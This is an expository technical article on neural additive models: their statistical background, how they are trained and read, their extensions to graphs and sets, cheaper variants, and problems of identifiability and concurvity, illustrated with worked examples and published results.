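# Neural Additive Models and Their Extension to Graphs and Sets

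## Additive models, graphs and sets: the background

An additive model makes its prediction by adding up separate terms, each of which depends on one input or a small group of inputs. Statisticians have used such models since the 1980s, mostly on tables in which every row is a case, such as a patient or a house, and every column is a measured property. Neural additive models are a newer version in which a small neural network computes each term. Since 2024 researchers have extended the idea to data that does not fit into a table, namely graphs (such as molecules and citation networks) and sets (such as the blood tests in a patient's record). All these models are appealing because their predictions are plain sums, so a person can look at any one term and see how much it added.

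### From straight lines to curves

The measured properties go by the name of features, and the quantity to predict is the outcome. The simplest rule for getting from one to the other is the linear model,

$$E[y \mid x] = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_Dx_D$$

The left side is the average outcome among cases with features $x_1$ to $x_D$. On the right, $b_0$ is a constant (the intercept) and every other $b$ is a slope that a computer fits to past cases. Linear models are easy to interpret. If $x_1$ is age, one more year changes the prediction by $b_1$, whatever the other features are. But linear models are often wrong because many real relationships are curved. For example, both very high and very low body temperatures are dangerous, which a single slope can't represent.

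Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum and dropped the straight lines. In the notation now common, their model is

$$g(E[y \mid x]) = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_D(x_D)$$

Each $f$ is a shape function, a curve that turns the value of one feature into that feature's term. The modeler doesn't have to choose the form of the curve beforehand. Hastie and Tibshirani estimated it with a scatterplot smoother, which takes the data points near a given feature value, fits a short line through them, and moves on to the next value. With several features, they fitted one curve at a time and cycled through the features repeatedly.

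Later researchers fitted the curves in other ways. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) traces the change from splines (smoothly joined pieces of polynomial) to large collections of decision trees, and then to the neural networks that *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) used instead. The formula and its main limitation stayed the same. Each feature enters exactly one term, so the model cannot represent an effect that two features have only jointly.

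### Scores and probabilities

The function $g$ is the link. For an outcome such as a house price, $g$ usually leaves its input unchanged, so the sum is the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model predicts a probability, which has to lie between 0 and 1, but a sum of curves can be any number. The usual link is then the log-odds, $g(p) = \log[p/(1-p)]$, which maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The model adds up its terms to get a score $s$, then converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

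Agarwal and colleagues give the logistic function, or sigmoid, as an example of a link, though strictly speaking it is the inverse of one.

The conversion matters when interpreting the terms. For example, a hypothetical model of hospital deaths might have an intercept of −3, then add 2 for patients over 80 and another 2 for patients with low blood pressure.

| Patient | Score | Probability of death |
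|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 4.7% |
| Over 80 only | −1 | 26.9% |
| Low blood pressure only | −1 | 26.9% |
| Both | +1 | 73.1% |

On the score scale, each feature contributes 2 and the two together contribute 4. Probabilities don't add in this way. Either feature alone raises the risk by about 22 percentage points, but the two together raise it by 68, which is more than the sum of 44. The increase from low blood pressure also varies between patients. It is 22 points for a younger patient and 46 for a patient over 80. For every patient, though, a contribution of +2 multiplies the odds of death by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and a positive contribution always raises the probability.

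### Reading a model and explaining one afterwards

An additive model is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read the model's own calculation. The usual alternative is to train a black box, such as a deep neural network that mixes all the features across many layers, and then explain its predictions with a separate, post-hoc method. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods, in large part because they work on any model. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for inputs close to the case being explained. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to credit each feature with the average change in the prediction when that feature's value becomes fixed, taken over all the subsets of other features that might already be fixed.

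*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against explaining black boxes post hoc. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its user cannot tell where. Rudin adds that the higher accuracy expected of black boxes is often a myth when the data are structured and the features meaningful. Rudin concludes that, for decisions that deeply affect lives, nobody should use a black box without proof that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule.

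One of Rudin's examples shows how an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so a tool that used only those two could have produced the same pattern.

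The two parts of Rudin's argument are not equally strong. The claim about accuracy is a generalisation from experience, including a project on New York's electrical grid in which the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and it concerns data with meaningful features. Whether it also holds for graphs is a separate empirical question. The claim about faithfulness is closer to logic, but it doesn't prove much on its own, because an approximation can be wrong in places and still be useful.

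Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, strengthen that second claim. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction alone reveals. They prove that SHAP values are not informative when a decision tree could have any depth, but become informative once the user knows that the tree is shallow. Similarly, gradients, the local slopes of a model, are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be low. On this account, the complexity of the models is more of a problem than the explanation methods. The proofs cover tabular data. They also imply that a user can draw sound conclusions from post-hoc explanations when given a guarantee about the model's simplicity.

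An additive model can still be unclear. Agarwal and colleagues rightly say that their plots describe the model's calculation exactly, but they also note that such a model is only as interpretable as its features. Zhang and colleagues go further and urge caution about the word "interpretable", because additive models with quite different curves can predict equally well.

### Graphs and message passing

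A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) gives the examples of molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, and social networks, where the nodes are users and the edges are friendships. Each node usually has its own features, such as the type of atom. The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path from one to the other. Neighbours are at distance 1, a node is at distance 0 from itself, and two nodes with no path between them are infinitely far apart.

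Of the several kinds of prediction problems on graphs, two matter for additive models. In a node task, the model predicts a property of a single node. *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach, 2024) gives the example of deciding whether a social network user is a human or a bot. In a graph task, the model predicts one property of a whole graph, such as the toxicity of a molecule. The difference affects what counts as an example. The PubMed dataset, a standard node task, is a single citation network of 19,717 papers on diabetes, each with a label, whereas a dataset of molecules contains thousands of small graphs, each with one label.

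The standard tool for both is the graph neural network, and most graph neural networks work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were variants of this one scheme. Every node $v$ starts with a list of numbers $h_v$, normally its features. Each round, or layer, then has two steps:

$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

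In the first step, a learned function $M$ computes a message to node $v$ from each neighbour $w$, using the numbers at both nodes and any features $e_{vw}$ of the edge between them. The node adds up these messages. In the second step, another learned function $U$ computes the node's new numbers from this total and its old numbers. For a graph-level task, a final "readout" function turns the numbers at all the nodes into one prediction.

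A small example shows how information travels through a graph. Three nodes in a row, A–B–C, start with the values 1, 0 and 5, and in each round every node adds its neighbours' values to its own. After one round the values are 1, 6 and 5; A is unchanged because its only neighbour, B, had the value 0. After the second round A has the value 7, of which 5 came from C through B. A node's numbers after $L$ rounds can depend on any node within $L$ edges. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, catalogue more than 200 architectures, some of which reach farther through longer-range or global connections.

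With plain addition, one can still tell where each part of the 7 came from. In a real network this is generally impossible, because $M$ and $U$ are nonlinear and mix a node's features with those of its neighbours in every round. Graph neural networks are therefore considered black boxes. For the same reason, GNAN, the Graph Neural Additive Network of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, weights nodes by distance instead of using message passing.

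Message passing does predict well, though. Gilmer and colleagues tested it on QM9, a common benchmark of about 134,000 small organic molecules. The network predicted 13 properties that chemists had computed with density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method that takes about an hour for one of the larger molecules in the set. For 11 of the 13, its error relative to the computed values was within "chemical accuracy", the margin chemists accept.

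### Sets and the order of their elements

The nodes of a graph have no natural order, but a computer has to store them in some order, and a prediction about the whole graph should not depend on that arbitrary choice. A molecule is no more toxic for having its carbon atoms listed first. The name for this requirement is permutation invariance: the output stays the same under any reordering of the inputs. (In a node task the matching requirement is that reordering the nodes reorders the predictions in the same way.)

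Sets raise the same issue without any edges. A set input is an unordered collection whose size can differ from case to case, so it has no fixed columns for a linear model to attach slopes to. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, studied functions of the form

$$r\big(\varphi(x_1) + \varphi(x_2) + \dots + \varphi(x_M)\big)$$

Here the same function $\varphi$ processes every element, and a second function $r$ processes the sum of its outputs. The resulting function is permutation invariant because the order of addition makes no difference. Their theorem also establishes the converse for elements from a countable set: every permutation-invariant function has this form. The result is weaker for elements that vary continuously. According to *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), the form can approximate any continuous invariant function on sets of a fixed size arbitrarily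 closely.

The structure also helps in practice. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to predict the sum of up to 10 digits, then tested them on up to 100. Deep Sets generalized to the longer inputs much better than recurrent networks, which process the digits as a sequence.

This model is additive if $\varphi$ returns a single number and $r$ only adds a constant and applies the inverse link. Each element then makes its own contribution to the score. In general, though, $\varphi$ may return many numbers and $r$ may mix them freely, so the sum over elements does not guarantee that each element has a definite share of the result.

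Sets and graphs are closely related. Veličković points out that a graph neural network reduces to Deep Sets when the graph has no edges, since nodes then have no neighbours to send them messages. The elements of a set can also be graphs.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

Four measures recur in comparisons between these models.

- Accuracy is the share of cases that the model puts in the right class. It misleads when one class is rare: if 5% of patients die, a rule that always predicts survival is 95% accurate.
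- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision (the share of flagged cases that really are positive) over all levels of recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags). Guessing gives roughly the share of positives in the data, so 0.05 in the hospital example.
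- MAE, the mean absolute error, is for numerical outcomes. It is the average gap between prediction and truth, in the outcome's own units, and lower is better.

A bare "AUC" usually means AUROC, but Agarwal and colleagues define theirs as the area under the precision-recall curve.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the rarity of positive cases is not in itself a reason to prefer AUPRC, although many papers treat it as one. Swapping a positive case with the negative case ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. The choice of metric should therefore depend on how the scores will be used. AUPRC suits a user who will act only on the highest-scoring cases and needs to avoid false alarms. It also tends to rise more when the model improves on whichever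 subgroup has more positive cases, which McDermott and colleagues regard as a reason to avoid it where fairness between groups matters.

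## How a neural additive model computes and displays its terms

In the neural additive model (NAM) of Agarwal and colleagues, each shape function is a separate neural network that takes one feature and outputs one number. The networks aren't connected, so a patient's temperature can't influence the term for age.

### One prediction, step by step

A typical network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU unit in the first layer produces a bent line, flat on one side of some value and sloping on the other. Many bent lines added together can approximate any smooth curve.

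For example, suppose that a hypothetical model predicts death in hospital from age, temperature and blood pressure, and that its age network has only two hidden units:

$$0.5\max(0,\ 0.05(x-50)) + \max(0,\ 0.1(x-80))$$

The output is zero up to age 50, rises slowly until 80, and then faster. For a patient aged 84, the first unit gives 0.05 × 34 = 1.7 and the second gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the output is 0.85 + 0.4 = 1.25.

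Before displaying the terms, Agarwal and colleagues centre each network's output by subtracting its average over the training data and adding that average to the intercept.

| Feature | Value | Network output | Training average | Centred term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 84 | 1.25 | 0.45 | +0.80 |
| Temperature | 39.5 °C | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 120 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

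If the intercept was −3.25 before centring, it is now −3.25 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.40 = −2.20. The score is −2.20 + 0.80 + 0.70 − 0.30 = −1.00, which the sigmoid turns into a 26.9% risk of death. Centring doesn't change the prediction, but it makes the terms easier to read, because a positive term now means that the feature raises the patient's score more than it does on average. The fever's term of +0.70 roughly doubles the odds of death compared with an average temperature term, which would give a risk of 15.4%.

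Agarwal and colleagues add that deleting a centred term does not bias the predictions. Strictly, this holds for scores but not for probabilities. For example, two patients with scores of −3 and +1 have an average score of −1, which corresponds to a probability of 26.9%, but their average probability is 38.9%.

### Training the networks together

A NAM trains all its networks at once, whereas Hastie and Tibshirani fitted one curve at a time. It uses backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. For a yes-or-no outcome $y$ (1 or 0) and a predicted probability $p$, the error measure is cross-entropy, and its slope with respect to the score is $p - y$. Because the score is a sum, the slope with respect to each network's output is the same. If the 84-year-old survived, this slope is 0.269 for all three networks, and the update pushes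 all three terms down. The networks still learn different things because each groups the patients by its own feature. The age network's output at 84, for example, depends on the errors for everyone of about that age, whatever their temperature.

The full training objective adds two penalties to the average error $\ell$:

$$\text{average of}\left[\ell(x,y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} f_k(x_k)^2\right] + \lambda_2\,\gamma$$

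The sum of squares is the output penalty, which keeps a term near zero unless the data support it. The last part, $\gamma$, is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training also uses dropout, which switches off random hidden units at each step, and feature dropout, which switches off whole networks. Feature dropout is meant to spread credit among correlated features, since an additive model can otherwise shift credit between them with little effect on the predictions. It did little in the original experiments, where tuning set its rate to zero on four of the five datasets.

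Agarwal and colleagues train many NAMs on different random splits of the data and average them. Averaging the scores, rather than the probabilities, keeps the ensemble additive because the average of several sums equals the sum of their terms' averages.

### Exponential units for sharp jumps

Some real relationships have jumps, such as a sudden drop in risk that may occur at the blood pressure at which doctors start treatment. Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks tend to smooth such jumps away. They tested this on a deliberately jagged dataset with 100 evenly spaced inputs. They gave each input a random probability and drew 100 yes-or-no labels for it with that probability. A network with 1,024 ReLU units learned a fairly smooth curve that missed most of the jags, even after 10,000 passes through the data. The weakness was in the training, because the network was big enough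 to fit the points and the problem disappeared when every training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch.

Their solution was the exponential unit, or ExU:

$$h(x) = f\big(e^{w}(x-b)\big)$$

An ExU multiplies its input by $e^w$ rather than by the weight $w$, as an ordinary unit does, so a weight of only 4 gives a slope of about 55. The function $f$ is a ReLU with a maximum value. If that maximum is 1, a unit with this slope outputs 0 below $b$, rises to 1 over a distance of 1/55 (about 0.018), and then stays at 1. Each unit is in effect a single step, so a weighted sum of 1,024 units can approximate almost any step function.

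A network that can fit any step function can also fit noise. The jagged test measured this ability to fit noise, since its probabilities were random. ExU networks therefore need heavy regularisation. Tuning on a card fraud dataset gave a dropout rate of 0.8, which switches off about four in five hidden units at each training step.

There is little evidence that ExUs improve predictions. In the original experiments, they helped on the fraud data (an AUC of about 0.980 against 0.974) and made no difference on MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients. The tuning procedure selected ordinary units on the other three datasets. In *Structural Neural Additive Models*, Luber, Thielmann and Säfken (2023) compared the two directly. ReLU did better on three of four datasets, and ExUs did slightly better on the fraud data. The gap was clearly larger than the variation between test folds only on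 California house prices. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bouchiat and colleagues for the conclusion that ordinary ReLU seems to work better in practice.

An ExU with ReLU outputs zero for inputs below its shift $b$, and training can move $b$ anywhere. *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) argues that the unit outputs zero for every negative input, and so can't learn from it, because $e^w$ is always positive, but the proof leaves out $b$. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) still uses ExUs for features with sharp local effects, but replaces the capped ReLU with smoother functions.

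The choice of unit affects interpretation even when it doesn't affect accuracy. On MIMIC-II, the ExU curves were visibly jumpier, but both kinds of unit reached an AUC of about 0.829, so predictive performance gave no reason to believe one set of curves over the other.

### Plots and importance scores

A NAM is displayed as a page of graphs, one per feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its centred term on the vertical axis. Agarwal and colleagues draw the curve from each member of the ensemble as a thin, semi-transparent line. They put pink bars behind the lines, darker where there are more training cases. The lines overlap where the members agree and fan out, usually over pale bars, where the data do not determine the curve well. Agreement is only weak evidence that a curve is right, because all the members share data and design and can make the same mistake.

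A reader could compute a prediction by hand from these graphs by adding the heights of the curves at the patient's values to the intercept.

With dozens of features, it helps to know which graphs to look at first. Zhang and colleagues give the importance score that Agarwal and colleagues suggested, which is the mean absolute deviation of a term from its average over the $N$ training cases:

$$I_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|f_k(x_{n,k}) - \bar f_k\right|$$

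After centring, $\bar f_k$ is zero and the importance score is the average absolute value of the term. It measures how much a feature matters across a population, which can differ greatly from how much it matters to one person. If a yes-or-no feature is present in a share $q$ of cases and changes the model's output by $g$, its importance score is $2q(1-q)g$. A condition that affects 1% of patients and multiplies their odds of death by 20 ($g = 3$ in log-odds) scores 0.06. A trait that half the patients have and that raises the odds by 22% ($g = 0.2$) scores 0.10, so it ranks above the condition, and a reader who looks only at the top-ranked graphs could miss the more dangerous feature.

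### The original experiments

Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with five other methods on four datasets. Two of the methods, regression and a single decision tree, are simple. A third, explainable boosting machines (EBMs), is a type of additive model that builds its curves from boosted decision trees, which are many small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. The other two, XGBoost and a deep network, are black boxes that can combine features freely. A higher AUC or a lower root mean squared error (RMSE) indicates better performance. RMSE resembles MAE but gives more weight to large errors.

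| Model | Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices (RMSE) | Credit scores (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.34 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.90 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.49 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.51 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.35 |
| Deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.32 |

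The paper's AUC values look more like AUROC than the area under the precision-recall curve, which is how the paper defines AUC. Only 0.17% of the card transactions were fraudulent, and a precision-recall area of 0.98 would mean almost perfect detection. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) later reported an AUROC of 0.977 for a NAM on the same data.

NAMs did about as well as EBMs on every task, and they were close to the black-box models on the two classification tasks. The gap was wider on house prices, where the NAM's typical error was about $56,000 and the deep network's was about $49,000. Geography probably explains part of this gap. The NAM's curve for longitude jumps near 122.5° and 118.5° west, the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the model can only add a longitude term to a latitude term, so it can't raise prices in a city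 without also raising the longitude term for every other place on the same meridian.

Since NAMs matched EBMs but did not beat them, the main argument for using neural networks was their flexibility. One demonstration was multitask learning, where a model predicts several related outcomes at once. Each feature gets several small networks, and each task has its own weighted sum of them, so there is still one curve per feature and task. On six artificial tasks with 2,500 training examples, the multitask NAM had a mean squared error of 0.712, against 1.083 for NAMs that learned each task separately. Random noise in the outcomes accounts for about 0.69 of each figure, so the multitask model had learned nearly everything it could. On real re-arrest records from Florida, with men and women as separate tasks, AUROC rose only from 0.737 to 0.739.

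Editing could also be useful in the re-arrest model, whose term for race gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk than white defendants. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping such a feature during training and setting its term to zero afterwards. If the modeller removes the feature before training, correlated features are likely to absorb the bias, which makes it harder to find. Setting the race term to zero removes the bias only to the extent that training has put it in that term.

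### What a shape function can reveal

The best-known example of reading an additive model is older than NAMs. In the mid-1990s, a project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on patients. They decided this because another system in the study, which learned readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

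The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatics. The neural networks had almost certainly learned it too. The researchers knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they worried that the networks might contain other such patterns that nobody had noticed.

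Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted an additive model with boosted trees and included ten terms for pairs of features. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and its asthma term was again negative. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, a problem the original project had not recognised. They suspect that, as with asthma, these patients get faster and more aggressive care. They suggest setting such a term to zero or having an expert redraw it.

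Other graphs showed quirks in the records. The curve for heart rate was high at both ends and featureless between 40 and 120. The dataset contained no heart rates in that range, because someone had coded all normal or unmeasured rates as 0. Similarly, in the MIMIC-II model of Agarwal and colleagues, risk dipped suddenly at a value of 332 on a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood. Most patients had never had the test, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Doctors tend to skip the test for patients who seem healthy, so the dip reflected the lower risk of patients without a measurement.

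These cases are a good argument for readable models, but people who knew the hospitals had to explain the graphs. The MIMIC-II model also has a term that looks just like the asthma one, and it gives patients with AIDS a lower risk of death. The doctors whom Agarwal and colleagues consulted thought this was probably right, since AIDS is one of the more treatable reasons for being in intensive care. A reader could not tell from the shapes of the two terms that the asthma effect is an artefact and the AIDS effect is probably real.

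Whether a term needs repair also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited pneumonia model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get, but becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide on that care. For the same reason, a shape function can't be used to predict what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's blood pressure. Caruana also warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human decisions or policies. The MIMIC-II curve for blood pressure has small drops at 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors step up treatment at those values.

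Errors that match people's expectations are harder to catch, because people investigate the terms that surprise them. The asthma term stood out because it had the wrong sign. If confounded data had instead exaggerated a risk that everyone expected, the graph would have looked fine.

### Cheaper ways to build the curves

With the layer sizes above, each feature's network has 6,401 parameters (weights and constants), so a model with a thousand features needs more than six million. Three later designs reduce this number in different ways.

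Radenovic and colleagues share one network among all the features. Their neural basis model (NBM) has a single larger network that takes in one number and puts out 100, the values of 100 basis functions $h_1, \dots, h_{100}$. Each feature's curve is a weighted mix of these:

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} a_{ik}\,h_k(x_i)$$

The neural basis model (NBM) uses a shared network that processes one feature at a time, so each curve still depends on a single feature and is as readable as a NAM's. The shared network has 62,820 parameters, and each extra feature adds only about 100, which makes the NBM smaller than a NAM once there are more than ten features. The NBM processed about five to seven times as many cases per second as the NAM and predicted slightly better on every dataset where both models could run.

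For someone reading the graphs, the most useful advantage of NBMs over NAMs is that their curves are more stable. Radenovic and colleagues trained each model 100 times on the house-price data, changing only the random starting weights. The curves' average standard deviation across runs was 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for NBMs. Most of the difference arose where data were scarce. A NAM's network for one feature has only that feature's few data points to learn from there, whereas the NBM's basis functions learn from all the features.

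Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, go further and don't train the network at all. Their model, GP-NAM, approximates a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby inputs have similar outputs. The approximation uses random Fourier features, which are cosine waves with random frequencies $z_s$ and offsets $c_s$:

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{s=1}^{100} w_{is}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{100}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{z_s x_i}{b_i} + c_s\right)$$

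The program picks the cosine waves once and keeps them fixed. The width $b_i$ controls how quickly the curve for feature $i$ can bend. Training adjusts only the intercept and the 100 weights $w_{is}$ for each feature, so it is an ordinary linear or logistic regression on the cosines. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and repeating it with the same waves gives the same curves.

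| Parameters | Lending data (5 features) | House prices (8) | Credit scores (39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 32,000 | 54,000 | 262,000 |
| NBM | 63,000 | 65,000 | 68,000 |
| GP-NAM | 501 | 801 | 3,901 |

One pass through the lending training set took 5.5 seconds for a NAM and 3.5 seconds for an NBM on a graphics processor, and 0.05 seconds for GP-NAM on a CPU. The faster models had similar accuracy. On the credit data, the AUROC was 0.799 for the NAM, 0.805 for the NBM and 0.804 for GP-NAM, and no additive method was best across all 14 datasets. This suggests that fitting a curve in one variable may not require a deep network. Luber and colleagues, drawing on classical statistics, reached a similar view. Their spline-based networks had fewer than 2,400 parameters, while their NAMs had over 500,000. With so few parameters, it is practical to compute confidence bands for each curve.

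Sharing or fixing the network doesn't reduce the number of curves, and 5,000 graphs are too many to read. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, have the model choose its features during training. The modeller decides on a number of networks, say 500, and each network learns which feature to use. At first its input is a weighted mix of all the features. A function called entmax makes the weights add up to 1 and can set many of them to exactly zero. Over the first 4,000 training steps, a "temperature" setting falls from 1 to 0.01 and concentrates the weight on a single feature. The program then fixes that choice, which makes each term a function of one feature, and continues training.

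The reduction in parameters is greatest for models that also have terms for pairs of features. With 500 features there are 124,750 pairs, and a NAM that covers them all needs about 850 million parameters. A version limited to 500 single features and 500 pairs needs 7.5 million.

Kishimoto and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with 561 to 5,000 features. With 500 single-feature networks, accuracy was higher than a full NAM's on three datasets and lower on three, always by less than one percentage point. With only 50 networks, it was lower on all six, by up to five points. Learned selection was still much better than choosing 50 features in advance by how informative each one is on its own. On small images of clothing, learned selection reached 82% accuracy and choosing in advance reached 57%, probably because the most informative pixels are neighbours that carry the same information.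 The method's advantages shrink below about 100 features. On two of the six datasets, the curves gave no accuracy gain over straight lines, since plain logistic regression was more accurate than every other model in the comparison, including the black-box models.

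## When a feature's term has a definite meaning

Readers might use a graph like the one for asthma to draw conclusions about a single feature. This assumes that the model's predictions determine its terms uniquely, a property statisticians call identifiability. Additive models often lack this property, so two of them can make the same predictions for every patient and still have quite different graphs.

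### Constants and centring

The simplest ambiguity is a constant shift. Adding any number $c$ to one term and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged:

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = [f_1(x_1) + c] + [f_2(x_2) - c]$$

Centring removes this freedom, because a shifted term would no longer average zero.

If a model's predictions are known for every combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, they determine its centred terms uniquely. Suppose that two models with centred terms, $f$ and $g$, make the same prediction for every combination. Then $f_1(x_1) - g_1(x_1) = g_2(x_2) - f_2(x_2)$. The left side depends only on $x_1$ and the right side only on $x_2$, so both equal a constant, and centring makes that constant zero. But if some combinations never occur in the data, two models can agree on every real case and still have different terms.

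Centring also makes each term relative to a population. In the hypothetical hospital model above, the 84-year-old had an age term of +0.80. In a hospital with older patients, the age network's average output might be 0.85 instead of 0.45. The same patient's term would then be +0.40 and the intercept would be 0.40 higher, so the predicted risk would be the same.

Terms for pairs of features bring more freedom. *SCAN* (2026) gives this example:

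$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2)$$

Both sides are the same function, but the separate term for $x_1$ rises on the left and falls on the right. The usual cure is an orthogonality constraint, which stops a pair's term from containing anything that a single feature could express. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) uses the sum-to-zero condition, under which a pair's term must average zero over either feature at every value of the other. If both features average zero, $x_1x_2$ passes this test. But $x_1(x_2+2)$ averages $2x_1$ over $x_2$, so it fails, and the $2x_1$ has to go back into the term for $x_1$. *SCAN* makes this correction after training, whereas *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) adds a penalty for overlap during training. (Graph models also have a freedom of scale, since a feature function can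 double while the distance function that multiplies it halves.)

None of this settles how two correlated features should share the credit for an effect that either could explain.

### Moving a whole curve between features

Suppose a hospital measures every patient's temperature with two thermometers that always agree, and each extra degree adds 0.1 to the risk score. A model could give the first thermometer a slope of 0.1 and the second a slope of 0. It could also use 0.05 and 0.05, or 0.5 and −0.4. All three choices give identical predictions, and centring the terms does not rule any of them out.

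This is an extreme case of concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of functions $g_1, \dots, g_p$ and a constant $c_0$, not all zero, such that

$$c_0 + g_1(X_1) + \dots + g_p(X_p) = 0$$

for every case in the data. (The functions should also not all be constant, or the definition would cover the harmless shift above.) Real data rarely satisfy this exactly, so Zhang and colleagues use an approximate version, in which some function of one feature is close to a sum of functions of the others: $h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j)$. For any number $\Delta$, the terms

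$$f_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i) \quad\text{and}\quad f_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j) \ \text{ for all } j \neq i$$

then give nearly the same predictions as the original ones. What moves between the features is a whole curve, of any size.

Checking the correlations between the raw features isn't enough to detect this. Siems and colleagues drew $X_1$ from a normal distribution and set $X_2 = |X_1|$. The two features are uncorrelated, but the curve $|x_1|$ reproduces $x_2$ exactly. When the target was $X_2$, a NAM divided the effect between the two features, and their terms had a correlation of 0.92. Flexible curves make the problem worse because more functions might match each other.

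### Two feature sets with nearly equal errors

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data from a known formula, taken from a 2022 paper by Kovács:

$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise}$$

Only three of the seven features appear in the formula, but the features are closely related. In particular, $X_5$ is $X_3^2$ plus a little noise, so $X_3^6$ is a good substitute for $X_5^3$. The noise in $Y$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the lowest RMSE any model can achieve is about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues trained NAMs on three sets of features, with five runs each.

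| Features | Test RMSE | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 | 0.0096 |
| $X_1, X_5, X_6$ (those in the formula) | 0.5281 | 0.0123 |
| $X_1, X_3, X_6$ | 0.5387 | 0.0092 |

Replacing $X_5$ with $X_3$ raised the error by 0.0106, about as much as the error varied from run to run. But the two models' graphs differ, since the first has a curve for $X_5$ and the second instead has a differently shaped curve for $X_3$.

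Better training wouldn't help much, because the formula implies that the swap raises the lowest achievable error only from 0.500 to about 0.5025. Choosing the most accurate model wouldn't lead an analyst to the right features either, since the model with all seven had the lowest error, though again by less than the variation between runs.

In this formula, $X_3$ affects $Y$ through $X_5$, so the $X_3$ model is not exactly wrong. It is misleading only if the reader takes its graph to show a direct effect.

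### A penalty on correlated terms

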